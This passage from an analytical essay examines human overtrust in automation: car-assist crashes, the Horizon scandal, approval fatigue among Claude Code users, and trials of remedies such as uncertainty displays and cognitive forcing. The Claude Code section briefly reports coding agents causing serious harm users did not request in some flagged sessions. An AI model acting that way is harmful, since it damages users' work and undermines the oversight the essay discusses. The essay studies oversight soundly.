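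The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. It cited his brief glances at the road, the earlier warnings and evidence that he understood the system. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and used the system in it. The NTSB's conclusion is less certain than the record of where he looked. People also look at navigation screens when they are steering, and the investigators had no record of how this driver behaved without BlueCruise. He declined an interview with them, but had told Ford that he was definitely paying attention. He may have known that the car could fail and believed that quick glances were enough to catch a failure. In that case, he overestimated his own ability, and possibly the car's too.

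Overtrust explains less of the second crash, in Philadelphia. The driver was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that alcohol, perhaps together with cannabis, had impaired her, and that she was probably using a phone. The camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. But when investigators tested a similar car with someone holding a phone on top of the steering wheel, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road.

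The NTSB included overreliance among the causes of this crash too, and criticised Ford for letting drivers use the system at that speed in roadworks. An impaired driver looking at a phone could have crashed without any automation. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

### Marketing and the Autopilot verdict

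A product's name can give drivers a false idea of what it does before they use it. Lawyers argued this to a Florida jury in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph in April 2019 while bending to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

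In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which asks the appeals court to throw out the award.

Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, who argued that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which takes Tesla's side, stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Both could be right, because a misleading name might contribute to a crash without being its main cause.

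A driver who bends down at 62 mph cannot see the road at all, so this behaviour suggests more reliance on the car than the San Antonio driver's glances do, though it could also have been an impulse. The verdict settles who must pay, subject to the appeal, but does not show what McGee believed about the car or where that belief came from. To find out how much the name matters, researchers could describe the same system to drivers under different names and ask what they would expect it to do.

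### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the postmaster who ran it liable, and it prosecuted some of them. Many of these shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that many thousands had been wrongly held responsible for losses. Each time the Post Office relied on Horizon's data to demand money, it asserted that the data was wholly reliable.

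The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports about 1,000 wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office's chair says in its *We apologise unreservedly* that payments to 9,100 people total more than £1.2 billion.

A postmaster could see that the cash in the branch did not match Horizon's figure, but not which of the two was wrong. Horizon's general accuracy was a poor guide too. Suppose 10,000 branches draw up accounts each month, the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and one postmaster in 2,000 steals from the branch. Each month there will be ten false shortfalls and five thefts. The software is right about 99.9% of accounts, but two-thirds of the shortfalls it reports are false, so an investigator who knew only the first figure would usually suspect innocent people.

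This mistake would be overtrust, but it cannot explain the whole scandal. The inquiry found that several senior people at the Post Office knew that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Someone who knows that a system makes errors but denies it is asking other people to overtrust it, rather than overtrusting it themselves.

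Courts and junior staff who accepted the Post Office's assurances may have overtrusted Horizon, but they were also trusting the Post Office. Knowing more about accounting software might not have helped them, because they needed to know about Horizon's own errors. The Post Office had a reason to play these errors down, since admitting them would have cast doubt on the debts it had collected and the convictions it had obtained.

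### Approving an AI agent's actions

Records of everyday use have an advantage over accident reports because they include the many occasions when nothing goes wrong. When coding agents have to ask for permission before acting, they leave clearer evidence than chatbot conversations do, because the software records the user's reply.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures for the product's users:

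- They approve 97% of requests for permission, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.
- They start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 97% approval rate does not show that people approve carelessly, because an agreement rate would hardly change if users stopped catching rare errors. Nor does the higher rejection rate for plans show that people read plans more carefully. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

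Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to test whether people notice danger. The testers did coding work with the agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

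Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it could also be that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who worked fastest and read least. The testers were also in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so some may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, which now uses an automated check in place of most permission requests. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed (about 5%). The testers were therefore least helpful where the check failed, probably because the commands it failed to flag also looked harmless to them.

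Over weeks and months, users also change how they supervise the agent. The Greek Courier's copy of Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who had used Claude Code for longer were more likely to let it run without approving each action. Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually, but notes that users had to change the default settings to work this way. Some may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start and only later learned how to get them.

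Another possible explanation is that people who had bad experiences with the agent stopped using it, which would make the remaining users more trusting on average even if nobody's trust had grown. Researchers could test this by following the same people over time, but some large samples don't allow that. For example, an analysis by Anthropic of how people use Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

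If trust did grow, the increase may have been justified. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which would be undertrust. But an agent that can complete a long task may still delete the wrong file along the way, and a user who no longer reviews its actions may not find out until they need the file.

### Selection and hindsight

Investigators write accident reports only after something has gone wrong, so these reports alone cannot establish how dangerous a habit is. Even if every driver who crashed had been looking at a screen, researchers could not determine the risk without also knowing how often other drivers looked at screens and arrived safely.

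The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The crash rate reflects both the crashes that automation prevented and those it contributed to, but it does not show how trust affected safety, because less attentive driving could have offset any benefit from steadier steering.

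Counts of accidents also depend on whether carmakers find out about them, so a company with a high count may simply keep better records. US regulators require carmakers to report certain crashes that involve partial automation. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and it learned of most of them from data its cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB contacted it.

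Hindsight is another problem, because anyone who knows that the Royal Majesty was close to Nantucket will see the red lights as an obvious warning. The second officer did not know this, and lookouts may often report lights that turn out not to matter. Suppose that one voyage in 1,000 goes far off course, and that lookouts report strange lights on all of those voyages and on one in 20 normal ones. After such a report, the chance that the ship is far off course is only about 2%.

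On these figures, the officer would have been right to think that the ship was probably on course, but he should still have checked, because a 2% chance of a $7 million accident is an expected loss of $140,000 and reading the Loran-C would have taken him about a minute. His mistake might have been complacency rather than overtrust, and an investigator who knew only that he had ignored the lights could not tell which.

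Usage logs record what people approved but not whether they should have approved it. Anthropic tried to fill this gap by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The figures also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because they exclude sessions that were not flagged.

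Accident files and logs don't include the harm that people avoided by deferring to a machine. The Royal Majesty had sailed with its GPS for about three years before the cable came loose, and nobody recorded how many navigation errors the GPS had prevented in that time.

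## Trials of ways to reduce overtrust

Accident reports seldom show whether someone ignored a warning because they overtrusted a machine or because they were careless. A trial can help by changing one possible cause and leaving the others alone. For example, if people accept fewer wrong answers once mistakes cost them money, carelessness was probably one reason they accepted them before. But a remedy may also reduce acceptance of wrong answers by making people accept fewer answers overall, including correct ones.

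### Lowering trust and calibrating it

The table compares two remedies on a yes-or-no task, using the earlier example of a user who accepts 76 of a system's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. One remedy halves the user's acceptance of all answers, and the other halves acceptance of wrong answers only.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final answers correct |
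|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| Halves all acceptance | 38 | 7 | 52.5% | 35% | 51 |
| Halves acceptance of wrong answers | 76 | 7 | 5% | 35% | 89 |

A researcher who reported only overreliance would rate the two remedies as equally good, although one makes the user lose 31 correct answers. With these acceptance rates, halving acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice would improve the final answers only if the system were right less than about 42% of the time. Almost any reduction in trust will therefore look like a success in an experiment where the advice is nearly always wrong.

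Few researchers had measured both kinds of error when Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed the field. Only 18 of the 96 publications they reviewed compared people's reliance with the best possible behaviour. Most compared average trust in a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and counted higher trust in the more reliable system as calibration. Others calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. Someone might expect four systems that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time to be right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. The correlation would be perfect, but the person would overtrust every system, the worst of them by 20 percentage points.

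The survey covered work up to November 2022 and found no field studies. Since then, researchers have tested a remedy on people at work, counted how often people changed their answers in both directions, and compared people's ratings with the system's accuracy on the cases they saw. Few trials have done all three.

### Showing doubt case by case

People may accept wrong answers because they cannot tell which ones are doubtful. If so, marking the doubtful answers should help, provided the marks tend to fall on wrong ones. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases and marks 25 answers as uncertain, 15 of them wrong and 10 right. A user who rejects the marked answers and accepts the rest will get 85 right, compared with 80 for accepting everything. If the marks were random, they would fall on about 20 right answers and five wrong ones, and the same user would get only about 65 right.

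Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tried a related remedy with 51 people who drove for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A tool recommended hours to work and estimated each driver's earnings. One group saw an average for each hour and for the week, and a second saw daily averages instead of the weekly one. A third group also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. A fourth saw these ranges with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

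Chen and colleagues expected the ranges to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible. Before the drivers had used the tool, the ranges raised trust instead, from 3.34 to 4.18 out of 5. The cautious wording removed this gain, leaving mean trust at 3.37. Drivers apparently took a range as useful information, not as a reason for doubt. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they paid somewhat more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average.

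Over the following days, drivers who saw ranges with cautious wording trusted the tool less than those who saw plain ranges. Yet they kept relying on it at a rate 27 percentage points higher than drivers who saw only hourly and weekly averages. The rate was just as high among drivers who saw daily averages with no sign of uncertainty, so expressing doubt may not have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues also counted drivers who did not complete the next day's survey as having reduced their reliance, although some may have tired of the study.

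The trust score is also flawed because one of its items was about reliance. Madsen and Gregor's original item was about believing the system "rather than myself" when uncertain, but Chen and colleagues changed it to say that the driver had followed the schedule when unsure. The trial also could not measure overreliance, because there was no record of which recommended hours were wrong for a given driver. It does show that displaying uncertainty can raise trust, which a designer who wanted to make users more careful might not expect.

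A language model can also express doubt in words, which Kim, Liao and colleagues tested in *I'm Not Sure, But*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that first-person doubt can reduce overreliance when people look up information. However, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" gives the user nothing to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* examines a more informative version, in which the model explains how the evidence affects its uncertainty. For example, a fact-checker who learns that two reports give different dates knows to check the date.

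Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about has worked less well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a trial in which 400 people answered two difficult questions from a law school entrance test and counted the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some participants saw advice with such words highlighted. Highlighting affected reliance less than the two other remedies in the trial and lowered people's opinion of the advice. Users may also misread it, because a model can be unsure which word to use but right about the fact.

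A system can go further and give no answer when it is uncertain. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to this in a series of personal finance decisions. An AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while the rest tended to accept less. Self-described experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although all of it was sound, which suggests that they grew tired of comparing it with their own views.

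Since all the advice was sound, the experiment could not test overreliance, but greater acceptance could be a risk when some advice is wrong. Suppose the system that is right 80% of the time withholds 20 answers out of 100, half of which would have been wrong. It then gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If withholding answers raised users' acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 80%, they would accept eight wrong answers instead of 14, so the harm would fall even though their overreliance rate rose. They would also miss ten right answers.

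### Telling users about a system's limits

People may also overtrust a system because they don't know its weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about those weaknesses helps. They recruited 418 people in Britain to judge an AI that assessed photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. One group saw no examples beforehand. A second group saw two examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw two in which it was not, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

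Each person then rated 15 assessments. The examples alone made little difference. People who learned about the limits differed from the group that saw no examples in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, but this depended on the measure. For ratings of trust in individual assessments, the difference was reliable for three of six measures of performance. For a general trust questionnaire, it disappeared once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for pre-existing differences between people.

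Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned from the introduction beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. But much of the larger figure could arise without anyone learning from the cases. If everyone gave every assessment a trust rating of 70, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would have no gap, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would have a gap of 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all of the variation in the gap. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions explained 5.4%.

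Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is weak evidence that experience does not improve calibration, because participants never found out which assessments were right. They also made no decisions, so the trial cannot show whether knowing about the limits would have led them to reject good assessments.

Information about a system's limits can be useful without lowering trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned what an automated car could and could not do. Their trust rose whether the car was more or less capable, perhaps because knowing when to take over made them trust the car more in general. Average trust scores alone would have made the information look harmful, but those with the less capable car had fewer accidents.

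### Awareness and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats awareness as one protection against overreliance. Article 14 requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and override or stop it. This duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

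There is little evidence that awareness alone is enough. Skitka's students and the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment knew that the machine could be wrong but usually followed it anyway. The Act, however, also concerns people's own tendency to defer.

A disclaimer that reminds users to verify an AI's answers comes closer to what the Act describes. In Bo and colleagues' trial, this was the only remedy that improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but only on the law school questions. It did not help when people estimated the number of jellybeans in a jar, perhaps because they had no good way to verify the AI's estimate. Similarly, a recruiter who knows about automation bias may be unable to act on that knowledge without time to read the applications. To test awareness alone, researchers would need to tell some overseers about automation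 bias, change nothing else about their work, and count the right and wrong outputs they rejected.

### Explaining the answer

An explanation can help people find a system's errors, but it can also make the system seem more competent. If users think a system is more competent just because it explains its answers, explanations should make them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, 16 people answered questions with help from ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default. They agreed with 33 of its 34 correct first answers and nine of its 13 incorrect ones. One participant judged the answers by how well ChatGPT explained them, and thought one explanation was good enough to submit as homework.

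The second study separated the effect of explanations from that of the answers. In it, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got them right. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

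An explanation that only makes users trust a system more can still improve their accuracy if the system is usually right, even though they get no better at finding errors. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by ten percentage points on a yes-or-no task. If the system is right 80% of the time, users gain eight correct answers in 100 and lose two. If it is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

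Sources and contradictions can improve that ability because they give people something to check. In the smaller study, participants found the right answer 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and on seven of those occasions they had checked sources. One participant had accepted an answer that depended on a mistake about the size of a Go board, then discovered the mistake by reading a source. But on four of the 30 occasions when participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

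Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If an AI says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them, which is much easier than finding the two numbers. An explanation of why one route through a city is the fastest may save no effort, because checking it means comparing the route with the others. The studies are good evidence that people sometimes accept wrong answers to save work. They also fit Moray's argument that people should check more when checking takes less effort.

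An explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that many explanations of complex models come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first. A doctor might approve of the reasons given for a diagnosis when the program had relied on something else, such as a mark on the scan. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer that experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such tests could correct a doctor's view of the program's accuracy, but they would not show whether a particular new diagnosis was wrong.

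### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing methods interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's advice. They may require a person to give their own answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or say why it could be wrong. If people defer because advice arrives before they have thought about the problem, these methods should reduce overreliance.

*AI Watchdog* concludes from earlier experiments that forcing methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites a trial in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People may not use a pause to think, and a pause may not help those who lack the knowledge to judge the case.

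Answering before seeing a system's advice does not always prevent overtrust. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, participants decided whether to fire before the robot spoke, yet they reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. The experiment had no comparison group that heard the robot first, so researchers can't tell whether deciding first helped at all. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' trial also answered before seeing any advice, so the remedies there reduced overreliance that remained despite this precaution.

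One of those remedies went further in forcing people to think for themselves. The advice gave the reasoning needed to reach an answer but not the answer itself. Participants became better at keeping their own correct answers when the advice was bad, but they took much longer. Bo and colleagues found that the remedies generally reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so no one could have spotted the mistake from their confidence.

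Cognitive forcing takes time and can frustrate users even when it reduces overtrust. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Suppose that answering before seeing the system's advice adds one minute to each of 100 cases and prevents three errors. That is about 33 minutes per error, which is worth a doctor's time for a missed tumour but not for a misspelt address. Users will probably turn off a frustrating method if they can, so a short experiment that doesn't let them will overestimate its benefit.

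### Paying for accuracy

If people accept wrong answers partly because they lose nothing by being wrong, putting money at stake should make them more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in three of their experiments on film questions, where the chatbot was nearly always wrong. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". The table compares them with participants who had no money at stake.

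| Study | "I don't know" with AI, no stakes | "I don't know" with AI, stakes | "I don't know" without AI, stakes | Right with AI, no stakes | Right with AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 41% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 39% | 7% | 14% |

In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the payments only at the start, and "I don't know" answers did not reliably increase. In Study 3, they reminded participants before every question, and the share of these answers rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who faced the same payments without AI. They had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no evidence that it did.

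Participants with AI would have done better to say "I don't know" far more often. Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake gave about 16 right answers and 76 wrong ones per 100 questions, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about three cents. Greed or laziness cannot easily explain these losses. People with AI probably believed the chatbot. In Study 2, their average confidence was almost as high with stakes (73.5) as without them (75.9).

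The payments changed how people used the chatbot. In Study 3, people asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, accuracy doubled from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overruled advice they had already seen. Lack of effort was therefore part of the reason people deferred, though apparently a small part. Payments larger than ten cents, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for accuracy made fewer commission errors. The theory that people defer to avoid responsibility would also predict this result.

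These experiments don't show how much correct advice people would reject if mistakes cost them money. People who asked for less advice decided before seeing it, so they could not have been avoiding only the wrong answers. If the chatbot had usually been right, the same caution might have lowered their accuracy. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a chatbot that answers, say, four in five questions correctly.

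### Letting people see failures

A person who has never seen a system fail may expect it never to fail, so seeing it make errors should help. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey offers some support for this. In one study, people who received false information about a system's reliability soon disregarded that information and adjusted to the performance they observed. Feedback on performance after a task improved calibration in several studies but had no effect in another.

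People can also react too strongly to errors. In another study from the survey, people judged a system whose reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% to be less reliable than one that had been 80% reliable throughout. Such a reaction would turn overtrust into undertrust, and the person might then ignore good advice.

Correcting a system's errors can have a similar effect. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only said whether the program was right, while others corrected the boxes. Those who corrected the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same. Everyone wrongly thought the program was getting worse over time.

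Honeycutt and colleagues got different results with a program that identified the topic of a text, when participants adjusted its list of relevant words. Adjusting the list did not lower trust, and people thought the program was improving, although its accuracy again stayed the same. Perhaps moving a misplaced box draws attention to an error, while changing a list of words feels like teaching the program one's own preferences. Either way, people's trust changed although the program's accuracy did not, so this kind of involvement would correct overtrust only by chance.

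Ordinary use may not expose people to enough failures to learn from. If a system is right 98% of the time, about 74% of people who try it on 15 random cases will see no errors. A trainer can add failures, but five errors in 15 cases might convince people that the system is right only two-thirds of the time. It would be better to tell trainees that the errors were specially selected and show them what the errors have in common. A pharmacist whose program misses many dangerous combinations of new drugs needs to learn to check new drugs. If she learned only to distrust the program in general, she would waste time checking its warnings about established drugs.

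Another approach is for a system to intervene only when a person seems to be relying on it too much or too little. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people saw a cue if they relied on a system while its accuracy was low, or failed to rely on it while its accuracy was high. They performed better than people who continuously saw information about the system's performance. Because the cue addresses both kinds of error, it does not have to lower trust overall. But it works only if the system can detect when its accuracy is low. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot's alarm compared two positions that were wrong in the same way, so a cue based on that comparison would never have appeared.
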